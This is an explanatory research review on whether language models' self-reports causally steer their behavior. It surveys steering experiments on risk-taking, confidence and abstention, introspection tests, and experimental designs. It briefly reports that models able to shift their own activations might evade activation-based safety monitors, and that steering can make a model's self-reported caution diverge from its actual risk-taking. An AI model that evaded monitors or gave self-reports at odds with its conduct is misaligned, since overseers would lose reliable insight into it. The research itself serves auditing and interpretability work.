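Training a model to describe itself differently alters weights it uses for many purposes, so the training may change its behavior by several routes at once. Activation steering is a narrower intervention because it doesn't change the weights. If the internal state that leads a model to call itself a risk-taker also helps make it gamble, strengthening that state should increase both. Two teams have run experiments of this kind, with results that seem to conflict. In one team's work, steering changed how models described their attitude to risk but hardly changed the risks they took. In the other's, steering a confidence signal made a model much more or much less likely to answer questions.

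### Building and scoring directions for risk

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* describes experiments on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers used a version of the 32-card game from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* and that paper's personality test, which never mentions risk. They added a game in which the model said how many times it would pump up a balloon, earning money with each pump but losing it all if the balloon burst. They also added a questionnaire that asked how likely the model was to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races. To rule out priming, they gave the games and the questionnaires in separate conversations.

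They built some steering vectors from instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" and its cautious opposite. They built others from descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as someone who skydives without hesitation, or from broad personality profiles that combine traits common among human risk-takers. Most vectors were the model's average activations on the risk-seeking text minus its average on the cautious text.

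The researchers also built vectors from each model's own choices, without any text about risk-taking. They showed each model 32 boards for the card game, ranked them by how many cards the model was inclined to turn over, and subtracted its average activations on the lower half from those on the upper half.

Steering then changed the activations *h* in a band of middle layers to

*h* + ασ*v*,

where *v* is the direction, σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along it, and α is the dose. The researchers ran every test with a positive and a negative dose and measured the difference. In the card game, for instance, they compared the values of

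log [*P*(more than 16 cards) / *P*(16 cards or fewer)],

reading the probabilities directly instead of having the model write an answer.

Almost any change to a model's activations will shift such a score a little. The researchers therefore injected eight random directions into each model and used the standard deviation of their effects as the unit. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a vector that shifts the score by 0.5 has an effect of 5 units. An effect counted only if it shifted the score the intended way and was more than 3.5 units from the random directions' average. A random direction should pass that test about once in 200 tries.

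### What changed self-reports and what changed choices

The table gives the median effects in these units.

| Source of the vectors | Behavior tests passed | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality test), 33.4 (risk questionnaire) |

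Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the self-report test in 31 of 40 cases and the behavior test in none of 40. Even at eight times the usual dose, their average effect on behavior was within the range of the random directions. At twice the usual dose, two of the "risk-seeking" vectors made Qwen play the card game more cautiously.

Vectors from instructions seem to be an exception, because they changed both self-reports and behavior. But an instruction to take maximum risks by flipping as many cards as possible is also an instruction to pick a large number. The researchers built another vector from "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", which do not mention risk. It affected the card game more than the maximum-risk vector did. When they removed this direction and 11 similar ones from the instruction vectors, 32% of the effect on behavior remained by their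 main estimate, and on average the remainder did not pass the test at any dose. About 65% of the effect on self-reports remained.

The result for trait descriptions bears most directly on whether self-reports steer behavior, because it comes from changing the self-report and watching the choices. It is evidence against a large effect. It can't exclude a small one, since a vector could have a real effect of 2 or 3 units and still fail the test. Steering was also weaker than ordinary prompting. When the researchers put the same texts in a system prompt, the effects were typically 11 times as large as at the usual steering dose, and the trait descriptions did shift behavior somewhat. The shift in behavior was about 15% of the combined shift in behavior and self-report, compared with about 51% for the instructions. (Even this small effect may come from the prompt's working as an instruction.)

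Steering may also have changed the questionnaire answers without changing a self-representation. A vector built from agreeing with the personality test's items shifted the test score more than any of the risk vectors did, and some vectors for choosing large numbers shifted it about as much as a weak risk vector. When the researchers also removed these surface directions, the trait vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-reports, so surface features explain only part of that effect. But the study also found that several nearly unrelated directions can change a model's self-reports, and the model might use one of the untested directions both to describe itself and to choose.

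The vectors from models' own choices have large effects, but they may represent favorable odds instead of a taste for risk. The boards differed in the number of loss cards and in how much a card could win or lose, and a model turns over more cards when the odds are good. A cautious woman will also turn over more cards when she hears that the odds have improved, but she has no reason to start calling herself a risk-taker. A vector from the card game had little effect on the balloon game, and vice versa. On average, the vectors kept only 7% of their effect outside their own game, which fits this explanation.

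### Making a model's report and conduct move apart

The researchers also tested whether they could control self-report and behavior separately in the same model. They combined a vector *B*, which changed behavior, with a vector *S*, which changed self-report:

(1 − β)*B* + β*S* or (1 − β)*B* − β*S*,

with β between 0.3 and 0.7. The plus sign should push the report and the behavior the same way, and the minus sign should push them apart. With the plus sign, both moved in the same direction 91% of the time. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

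This would be hard to explain if self-report and behavior depended on a single direction. Suppose *B* and *S* were both equal to one direction *u*. The opposed combination would then be

(1 − β)*u* − β*u* = (1 − 2β)*u*.

This raises both reported and actual risk-taking when β is below 0.5 and lowers both when β is above 0.5, so no value of β would separate them. In the experiment, opposed combinations separated them throughout the range, from 66% of the time at β = 0.3 to 87% at β = 0.7. But a higher β also made the effect on behavior much smaller, reducing it from 42.4 units to 8.8 in the card game.

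These percentages show only whether the two scores moved in opposite directions, not how far. A model whose report became slightly more cautious while its play became slightly bolder would count, even if it still called itself a risk-taker. The percentages also exclude cases in which the self-report vector alone failed to shift the risk questionnaire as intended. Including those cases lowers the overall rate from 77% to about 71%.

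Even so, the experiment matters for anyone who audits models using self-reports, because the researchers could make a model report taking less risk while it took more about as easily as they could do the reverse. This was harder in some models than in others, partly because some vectors that changed behavior also slightly changed self-reports. That weak link could have a common cause, so it does not show that reports influence choices.

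A single steering vector could change both choices and self-reports in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* suggests that fine-tuning may strengthen a connection that is weak in ordinary models. The training material could also matter. Wang and colleagues' vectors had to produce risky choices across many questions, on topics from money to social media posts, which would favor a general representation of risk. By contrast, a vector taken from one card game only had to distinguish good boards from bad ones.

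### Confidence and declining to answer

A model's confidence is also a kind of self-representation, although it concerns a single answer rather than a lasting trait. Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment to test whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain, or decline to answer.

In Phase 1, a model answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers measured its internal confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose, using other questions to rescale the probabilities so that they matched how often the model was right. To measure its spoken confidence, they showed the model the question and its answer in a separate pass and asked it to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

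In Phase 2, the model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% in Phase 1. The researchers then checked how well its confidence in Phase 1 predicted whether it would abstain. In the simplest version of their model, the rule for GPT-4o was

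*P*(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2.75 − 4.87*C*))),

where *C* is internal confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.4, the formula gives a 69% chance of abstaining, and at 0.8 it gives 24%. The rule works like a soft threshold, with the chance of abstaining falling gradually as confidence rises.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The formula predicts that the model is equally likely to answer or abstain at 56% confidence, but Kumaran and colleagues report about 77% from a version that also includes question difficulty. The direction of the effect is much clearer. Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty did, and better than subject matter or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. However, confidence explained less than half of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions, and the finding applies only to models that abstain fairly often. The researchers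 excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

Phase 2 is observational, so a common cause could explain its results. In the other two phases, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on different parts of the rule. Phase 3 interfered with the signal that the rule compares with a threshold, and Phase 4 changed the threshold.

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a certain percentage, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more, and its confidence in Phase 1 still helped to predict which questions it would decline. But it did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, where it should have answered. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used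 the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. The wording of the prompt may therefore affect whether a model uses its confidence this way.

Phase 3 used activation steering, which requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers ran it on Gemma. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it was far from abstaining and 25 on which it was close to abstaining. The steering vector was the difference between Gemma's average activations on the two sets. They then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of them without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. General damage to the model could not easily explain shifts in both directions.

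### How much of the effect went through confidence

Steering could have reduced abstention by making the model more confident, or by making it more likely to answer at any given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these routes. This method estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate factor, called a mediator. For example, if a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure is a mediator.

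The calculation has two steps. One step estimates how much the mediator changes with each unit of steering. Gemma's confidence moved from the abstain option toward the real answers by 0.11 per unit. The other estimates how much abstention changes with the mediator when steering is held fixed. In log-odds, the scale of the exponent in the formula for abstaining, that was −5.15 per unit of confidence. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, which was −0.55 before rounding of the separate figures. The total effect of steering was −0.82, so the share attributed to redistributed confidence was

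0.55 / 0.82 ≈ 67.1%.

By the same method, the researchers attributed another 26.2% to a change in the decision rule, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same confidence. The direct effect, which went through neither route, was −0.32, or 39% of the total. The three percentages add up to about 132% because, as Kumaran and colleagues explain, effects on this scale do not sum exactly. The 67.1% is therefore best read as a sign that the first route had a larger effect than the second, not as a portion of the total.

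Mediation analysis also assumes that no other effect of steering changed both the confidence and the decision. Steering does not guarantee this, because the researchers set the steering but only observed how confidence changed. The share hardly changed (71.0%) when they checked one possible source of error, the difficulty of the question, but other sources are harder to check.

### A vector close to the decision

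A more specific problem is that the analysis defines confidence partly by the model's inclination to abstain. For each question, the mediator is

*M* = change in *C*(best answer) − change in *C*(abstain),

where *C*(abstain) is the probability that the model gives to the abstain option. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever *C*(abstain) was higher than *C*(best answer). The mediator thus measures the change in the very gap that decides the outcome.

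Suppose Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 0.37 and abstaining 0.25, its averages without steering. It then answers. If steering changes these probabilities to 0.30 and 0.34, *M* is −0.07 − 0.09 = −0.16, and Gemma abstains. It's true that redistributed confidence caused the abstention, but that doesn't explain why the probabilities changed.

The steering vector could also represent doubt about the answer, an inclination to choose the abstain option, or a mixture of the two, because the researchers selected the two sets of questions by the gap in probability between the best answer and abstaining. In the high-confidence set, Gemma gave its answer an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12. In the low-confidence set, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. Both doubt and an inclination to abstain would change how often the model abstains, but only doubt would be a representation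 of the model's own performance.

The accuracy figures do not show whether the steering vector changed Gemma's confidence or mostly pushed it toward a particular option. As steering moved from high to low confidence, the share of questions that Gemma answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. The extra abstentions were only slightly better than random at avoiding wrong answers. A push toward a particular option would explain this, but so would a change in confidence, since Gemma's confidence was not a good guide to whether it was right.

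Kumaran and colleagues built the vector this way because they wanted to steer the representation that the model uses while it decides, and researchers commonly take a vector from the setting in which they will apply it. Two of their findings suggest that the relevant state exists before the final choice. Steering worked best about halfway through the model's layers, well before the output. And Gemma's activations in Phase 1, when it had no option to abstain, helped predict whether it would abstain in Phase 2. Steering with a vector built from Phase 1 activations would have been a cleaner test, because that vector could not contain a preference for an option the model did not have.

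The two steering experiments conflict less than they appear to, because the confidence vector resembles the risk vectors built from models' own choices. Both kinds of vector came from activations recorded just before a decision, and both had large effects on that decision. Neither experiment showed that a vector built from what a model says about itself changes its choices.

There may also be a real difference between confidence and risk-taking. A model about to answer a question computes how strongly it favors each option, so it has information about its confidence when it decides whether to abstain. A tendency to take risks across many situations need not be present in any single computation, as Blandfort and Pawar argue about behavior rates in general. Models might therefore use their confidence to regulate single answers without using a view of their own character to regulate their general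 behavior.

### Internal confidence and spoken confidence

The steering results concern internal confidence. For spoken confidence, Kumaran and colleagues have only predictive evidence. Spoken confidence was worse than internal confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o's spoken confidence scored 0.55 and its internal confidence 0.75. Yet in all four models, spoken confidence improved predictions of which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for internal confidence.

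The model gave its confidence ratings in a separate pass, so any influence on abstention must have come from an internal state that also produced the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a state in Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1. A simple statistical model using those activations explained 39% of the variation in spoken confidence and 58% of the variation in internal confidence. Each prediction used information that the other measure lacked. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state.

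This is a common-cause structure in which the state behind the spoken report may also help control the decision. Testing whether it does would require changing the part of the state that spoken confidence reflects while leaving internal confidence unchanged. The steering experiment did not separate the two. It also did not test whether a steered model describes itself as more or less sure, so it cannot show whether the spoken report and the decision would have changed together.

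### Noticing a planted thought

Other experiments change a model's internal state and then ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey calls this method concept injection. For example, Lindsey made a vector for capital letters by recording a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracting its activations on similar text without them. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. When Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

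When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named it about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported the injection before the concept had influenced anything they wrote, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. This makes the experiment a better test of access to internal states than most self-prediction studies, but it shows only that the internal state influences the report. Lindsey's criteria for introspective awareness require the report to be accurate and to depend on the state through a process inside the model. They also require the model to represent the state as its own before describing it, for which Lindsey offers only indirect evidence. None of the criteria requires the report, or the awareness behind it, to affect what the model does next.

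Another of Lindsey's tests comes closer to self-regulation. Lindsey inserts an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally says that the word was an accident. If Lindsey also injects the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model says it was intentional. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against its earlier internal state.

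A check like that would be the comparator in a control loop. The loop would be complete if the model used the result to correct its output, for instance by deleting a word it had not intended. In the experiment, the model only used the result to make another statement about itself.

### Changing internal states on request

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. A model had to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while trying not to think about it. Its activations contained more of the concept when it was told to think about the word, but some of the concept was still present when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. All the models showed the basic pattern, including the less capable ones.

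Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested this ability by adapting neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people watch a live reading of some part of their brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. They replaced the live reading with labeled examples. They recorded a model's activations on sentences about moral or immoral conduct, measured the activations along one direction, and labeled each sentence 1 or 0 according to the result. They then showed the model up to 256 labeled sentences without explaining the labels.

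Llama 3.1 8B could learn to predict the label of a new sentence when that label depended on a direction in the model's own activations. It did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as the difference between moral and immoral sentences. It did worse with directions that accounted for little of the variation in its activations, and it was much less accurate than a perfect predictor with access to those activations would have been. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

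The labels depended on the activations, which in turn depended on the sentences, so a reader who noticed that most of the sentences labeled 1 described good behavior could predict many labels without access to the activations. Li and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

The researchers also asked models to produce the activations that went with a given label. When the models could write their own sentences, they often succeeded, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes pushed its activations beyond their usual range. But a model that writes a kind sentence will have the activations that go with kind sentences, so it doesn't need to control them directly. In a harder version, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations while processing it. The effects were much smaller in this version but still detectable,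 and they were generally larger in bigger models.

Li and colleagues point out that models with this ability might evade safety systems that monitor activations for signs of harm. That would be a serious problem, but changing an internal state is not the same as regulating conduct. In both the harder version and Lindsey's test with the word "aquariums", the researchers fixed the sentence in advance, so the model's visible behavior was supposed to stay the same regardless of its internal state. Li and colleagues also found that the changes mostly disappeared at the model's last layer, just before the output. A model might hold a thought about honesty in this way without changing its answer.

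## What evidence would show that a self-report steers behavior

Suppose a risk-trained model writes "I'm cautious" and then turns down a gamble it would usually take. The words could be the cause, because they are in the context window when the model chooses. The cause could also be the internal self-representation that led the model to write them, which might have had the same effect if nobody had asked for a self-report. Or the model could be following a self-description it learned in training, which affects its choices in every conversation.

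Each of these possible causes needs its own tests, because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. For example, a model could have a lasting view of itself that affects its choices but never comes up in conversation. Each test also needs a possible result that would count against the cause being tested.

### Setting the words

The words are the easiest cause to test, because a researcher can fill in a risk-trained model's answer herself, choosing "risky" or "cautious" at random, before she offers it a gamble. The weights and the question are the same either way, so any difference in gambling must come from the answer. (In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the questions changed along with the answers.)

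A difference would still not show that the model treated the words as a description of itself, because the word "cautious" might make careful choices more likely wherever it appears. A researcher can check this by attributing the same sentence to the user. Suppose the model gambles 90% of the time after an unrelated remark, 75% after the user says "I'm cautious", and 60% after the sentence appears in the model's own turn. Half of the 30-point drop then comes from having the sentence in the conversation, and half depends on who said it. If the rate were 60% in both cases, the speaker would make no difference.

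This comparison can mislead in two ways. A model may take the user's "I'm cautious" as a hint to be careful itself, which would hide an effect of its own statement. It may also disown words that someone else put in its turn, as Claude Opus 4.1 did when Lindsey inserted the word "bread". Using only answers that the model fairly often gives by itself would reduce the second problem.

For a longer description, a better comparison is the same text about another agent, such as telling the model that an AI system called Orion avoids gambles. If the model then gambles less, the text may have prompted caution without changing how the model sees itself. But a model can apply what it learns about someone else to itself, as Wu and colleagues' models seem to have done with Sam, so the researcher should also ask the model about itself. If the text about Orion reduces gambling but doesn't change self-reports,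 the model didn't need a description of itself to gamble less. If it changes both, this comparison can't show whether the model needed one.

If a model gives its self-report in one session and its behavior is tested in another, the words of the report can't influence the behavior, though a common cause could still produce both. If the report and behavior match within a single session but not across separate ones, as happened for sycophancy, a lasting self-representation is a poor explanation for the match.

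### Changing the state behind the words

To test the internal self-representation, the researcher has to change it while holding the trained disposition fixed. The trained disposition here means whatever the gambling training put into the model, not the model's overall tendency to gamble. If it meant that tendency, no self-description could ever pass the test, because any change in how much the model gambles would count as a change in disposition. With activation steering, the researcher can hold the trained disposition fixed by leaving the weights alone.

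The steering vector must also leave out the disposition itself. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter is unsuitable because it keeps a hidden behavior's own direction active, so using it while the model chooses would probably strengthen the behavior along with the report. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* avoids this problem by building vectors from descriptions of a risk-taking person. Those vectors changed self-reports but barely changed choices, which counts against the claim that self-reports steer behavior.

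Changing a model's choices by imposing a strong self-description would not show that the weaker one the model forms by itself also affects them. Researchers can test the model's own self-description by blocking the proposed pathway. If gambling training works partly by changing the model's view of itself, keeping that view as it was before the training should weaken the training's effect. If the training works only through the disposition to gamble, keeping the view fixed should not change how often the trained model gambles.

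In a language model, researchers can try to block a pathway by removing a direction from the activations wherever it appears. For activations *x* and a direction *q* of length 1, they replace *x* with

*x* − (*x* · *q*)*q*,

which has no component left along *q*. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* reports such removals at every layer and every token. When the researchers only edited the steering vectors, removing the directions of other self-report vectors left 72% to 76% of the trait vectors' effect on self-reports. When they removed the same kinds of direction from the model's activations throughout, only 32% to 38% remained. Vectors that look separate where researchers add them can therefore depend on the same later computation.

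Removing the self-report directions from the vectors that changed behavior left 92% to 97% of the vectors' effect on behavior. But the model could still form a self-representation after the researchers add the edited vector. To rule this out, they would have to remove the self-report directions throughout the model while it chooses.

Blocking can also damage the model's other abilities. In another test, the researchers removed 12 directions for surface features, such as choosing large numbers, while models filled in the questionnaires. This eliminated the effect of steering, while removing the same number of random directions left 99% of it. However, removing the surface directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so the models may have lost some of their ability to answer on a numerical scale. Similarly, a model that gambles less after such a removal might simply have become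 worse at comparing payments, so the researcher would need to check that it can still compare them.

Kumaran and colleagues did not hold confidence fixed, so their mediation analysis depends on assumptions that a successful block would make unnecessary.

### Crossing the behavior with the description

Testing a self-description learned in training requires a different design, because training changes the model's weights. Researchers can train some copies of a model to gamble and others to play safe, then train half of each group to call themselves risky and half to call themselves cautious. The description contradicts the trained behavior in two of the four resulting groups. The invented rates below show how often each group would gamble if only the trained disposition affected its behavior, and how often it would gamble if the self-description did too.

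| Trained behavior | Installed self-description | Only the disposition matters | The description also contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Risky | 90% | 90% |
| Risky | Cautious | 90% | 60% |
| Cautious | Risky | 10% | 40% |
| Cautious | Cautious | 10% | 10% |

The effect of the disposition is the average rate in the two risk-trained groups minus the average in the two caution-trained groups. If only the disposition matters, that is

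(90 + 90)/2 − (10 + 10)/2 = 80 points.

The effect of the description compares the groups that call themselves risky with those that call themselves cautious:

(90 + 10)/2 − (90 + 10)/2 = 0 points.

If the description also contributes, the effect of the disposition is

(90 + 60)/2 − (40 + 10)/2 = 50 points,

and the effect of the description is

(90 + 40)/2 − (60 + 10)/2 = 30 points.

The groups whose description matches their behavior gamble equally often on either account, so only the mismatched groups can reveal the 30 points.

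With 100 independent choices in each group, the estimate of 30 points would have a margin of error of about 8 points. But one model's choices are not fully independent, because the same chance effects of training influence them all, so the researcher should train several models for each group. She should also confirm that the risk-trained models call themselves cautious after the second round of training, in new conversations and under different wordings. Otherwise a result of zero might mean only that the training failed to change how the models describe themselves.

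A larger worry is that the second round of training may partly undo the first. Training a risky model to write about caution could reduce its gambling even if it never used the description. The researcher can reverse the order of the two rounds, and she can train a further set of models on the same sentences about Orion. Suppose those models gamble 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time, in the order of the table. The effect of Orion's description is then

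(90 + 20)/2 − (80 + 10)/2 = 10 points.

Only the other 20 points would depend on the description being about the model. If Orion's description also had a 30-point effect, the experiment would provide no evidence that self-description has any special influence.

Hao and Ho come closest to the description part of this design, using five competing self-descriptions. But they did not also train opposing dispositions, or train a comparison group on the same descriptions attributed to another system.

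### Creating a mismatch

A self-description could pass all these tests and still only push behavior in one direction. Self-regulation also requires the model to respond to a difference between the description and its behavior. Suppose a model calls itself cautious and then gambles in eight of ten rounds. To test for self-regulation, a researcher could show it both facts without comment, let it play ten more rounds, and then ask it to describe itself again.

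Suppose a model that calls itself cautious is shown that it often gambles. If it then gambles less and still calls itself cautious, it has treated the description as a standard for its behavior. If it keeps gambling and now calls itself a risk-taker, it has treated the description as an inaccurate record. A researcher can therefore measure the difference in direction of fit between the shopper's list, which guides what he buys, and the detective's, which records it. A model that changes neither its behavior nor its description gives no sign of using the comparison between them.

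It is just as important to test the opposite mismatch, in which a model calls itself a risk-taker but has mostly taken the sure payment. If the self-report steers behavior, the model should gamble more after seeing its record. If it becomes more careful in both cases, it may have interpreted the record as criticism instead of using it to bring its behavior in line with its self-report. The researcher should also present the same record to the model as another player's, to find out whether the record matters because it is the model's own.

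*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* proposes a related experiment as future work, in which models trained to reason would receive feedback on earlier mismatches between their self-reports and behavior and try to close the gap. A model can close the gap by changing only what it says about itself, so researchers would have to measure the report and the behavior separately to show regulation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* used steering to create many mismatches, but the experiment never showed the models their answers and choices together, so they had no chance to correct either.

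### Interventions that change several things at once

All of this assumes that a researcher can change a model's self-description without changing much else. Psychologists can rarely do the equivalent with people, and it is the strongest objection to the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that Woodward and Hitchcock place on an intervention. Applied to self-description, they are:

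1. The intervention alone determines the self-description, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. The intervention does not affect behavior by any route that bypasses the self-description.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects behavior by another such route.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of behavior unchanged.

Random assignment satisfies the third condition. Writing the answer into the model's turn satisfies the first condition for the words of the self-report, since the model's own inclination no longer affects them. Steering doesn't satisfy the first condition, because it adds to the model's existing self-representation. The second and fourth conditions are the hardest to meet, especially with fine-tuning.

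In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2020) argues that interventions on psychological causes are typically "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once, and "soft", meaning they influence their target without fully determining it. For example, a researcher might use therapy to reduce patients' negative thoughts and see whether their anxiety falls, but therapy may also give them hope and company, and some of the thoughts will remain. Eronen adds that psychological measurement is seldom good enough to reveal what else an intervention changed.

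Eronen's 2018 draft said that no conceptual tools existed for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. The 2020 paper says, more cautiously, that nobody knows how much these interventions can show. Neither position implies that mental states have no effects, and Eronen defends beliefs and desires as real causes in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*. The difficulty is finding out which states cause what, and it would remain even if language models' self-descriptions did steer their behavior.

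Part of the objection is weaker for language models than for people. Eronen argues in a draft that psychologists can realistically hold other causes fixed only across groups, and that results about groups do not carry over to individuals. Unlike a psychologist with a patient, a researcher can give one model the same conversation twice with a single word changed, and the model will not remember the first run during the second. This advantage is greatest when testing the words a model says in a conversation and smallest when testing a self-description it learned in training, because two training runs produce two different models.

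The comparisons with Orion and with the user control for particular side effects, such as bringing caution to mind, but not for side effects that nobody has thought of. Using several interventions with different weaknesses helps, because different wordings, vectors and training sets are less likely to all have the same unwanted effect. This makes the nine methods of building vectors in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* more convincing than one would have been.

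The objection also weakens positive results more than negative ones. If a fat-handed intervention changes both self-reports and choices, a side effect may have changed the choices, rather than the self-reports. If it changes self-reports but not choices, side effects could hide a real influence only by canceling it. Eronen's criticism therefore applies more strongly to Hao and Ho's positive results than to the finding that trait vectors did not change risk-taking.

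Negative results have a different weakness, because the researchers may have changed the wrong thing. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* illustrates the problem with total cholesterol. The total combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, with LDL, which promotes it, so setting it to a certain level could have different effects depending on the mixture. A questionnaire score may be ambiguous in the same way. A model could score as cautious because it represents itself as avoiding risk, because it expects the user to approve, or because something has made it favor low numbers. Only the first explanation involves the relevant kind of self-representation.

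A researcher who installs a self-description in a model should show that she has changed how the model represents itself, and not just how it fills in one questionnaire. Without a comparable check, hundreds of psychology studies seemed to support the theory that self-control is a limited resource that people use up. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) points out that researchers had never validated the tasks they used to manipulate self-control. When a team finally tested one of the most popular tasks, which involves crossing out letters under complicated rules, they found no evidence that it affected self-control.

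### Whether a report stays tied to its subject

One way to check is to change the text around a question while keeping its subject the same. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (Konrad, 2026) examines whether a model's report about a named intervention still tracks that intervention when the surrounding examples change. Konrad steers a model toward joy, anger, fear or calm and records its answers to questions about how it feels. The same model, without steering, then predicts what it would answer if steered toward one of these emotions, such as joy. In the main test, the prompt also contains four answers the model gave when steered toward a different emotion, such as anger, without identifying their source. The question is still about joy, so the anger answers should not affect the prediction.

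Konrad measures their effect as

source pull = overlap with the anger answer − overlap with the joy answer.

The overlap between two texts is twice the number of distinct content words they share, divided by the sum of their counts of such words. Suppose a prediction has six distinct content words and each recorded answer has four. If the prediction shares two words with the anger answer and one with the joy answer, the overlaps are 0.4 and 0.2, and the source pull is the difference, +0.2. A positive figure means the prediction is closer to the wrong answer, which here is the anger answer.

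The table gives the average over 240 cases for each model. The last three rows use a different format, in which the model also has to name the intervention involved in a field.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| From the wrong intervention, unlabeled | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Same, in the second format | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
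| Correctly labeled, with advice to ignore them | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Falsely labeled as the right intervention | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

A model fails Konrad's test if the 95% confidence interval for its source pull lies entirely above zero. All three models failed with unlabeled examples and passed with correctly labeled ones. Gemma and Llama also failed with falsely labeled examples.

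The failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If a prompt labels certain answers as the result of joy steering, a sensible predictor will use them, even when the label is false. Unlabeled examples right before a question also seem relevant. The correct labels came with advice to ignore the examples' content, so a model that passes with those labels may just be following instructions.

The models' predictions were also barely accurate even without examples. They scored about −0.02, while the models' own steered answers would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96. A score of zero counts as a pass, although it means a prediction is no closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Nobody was steering the model when it made its prediction, so the test measures what it knows about an intervention, not whether it can detect a state it is in.

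Konrad's underlying argument does not depend on these results. For any report that draws on an internal state, one could build a mechanism that gives the same answers to the same prompts without using that state. Accuracy in a fixed setting therefore can't show whether a report draws on the state, but changing the state or the surrounding examples might.

The test would be more useful with a self-report that is already accurate. A researcher could surround a question to a risk-trained model with answers from cautious models and measure its self-report, then measure its gambling in a matching conversation. If the report became cautious but the gambling stayed the same, the report would be a poor guide to any self-representation that controls the gambling. If both changed, the examples might have affected each directly. A report that stayed the same would be a better starting point for the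 other tests, but it would not be evidence of steering.

### How the main experiments compare

In the table, "met" means that the researchers carried out the test, whatever they found. Most entries in the first column are "partly met" because the intervention could also have changed behavior by another route. Bozoukov and colleagues did not meet that test because they scored only self-descriptions. Wu and colleagues partly met the test with another agent because they compared the two versions on a questionnaire. Kumaran and colleagues partly met the pathway test by estimating the pathway's share of the effect.

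| Experiment | Description changed, disposition held fixed | Same description of another agent | Same sentence from the user | Separate sessions | Pathway blocked | Mismatch created, with a chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* | Partly met | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* | Met | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
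| Kumaran and colleagues | Partly met | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Partly met | Not tested |
| Hao and Ho | Partly met | Not tested | Not tested | Met | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Partly met | Partly met | Not tested | Met | Not tested | Not tested |
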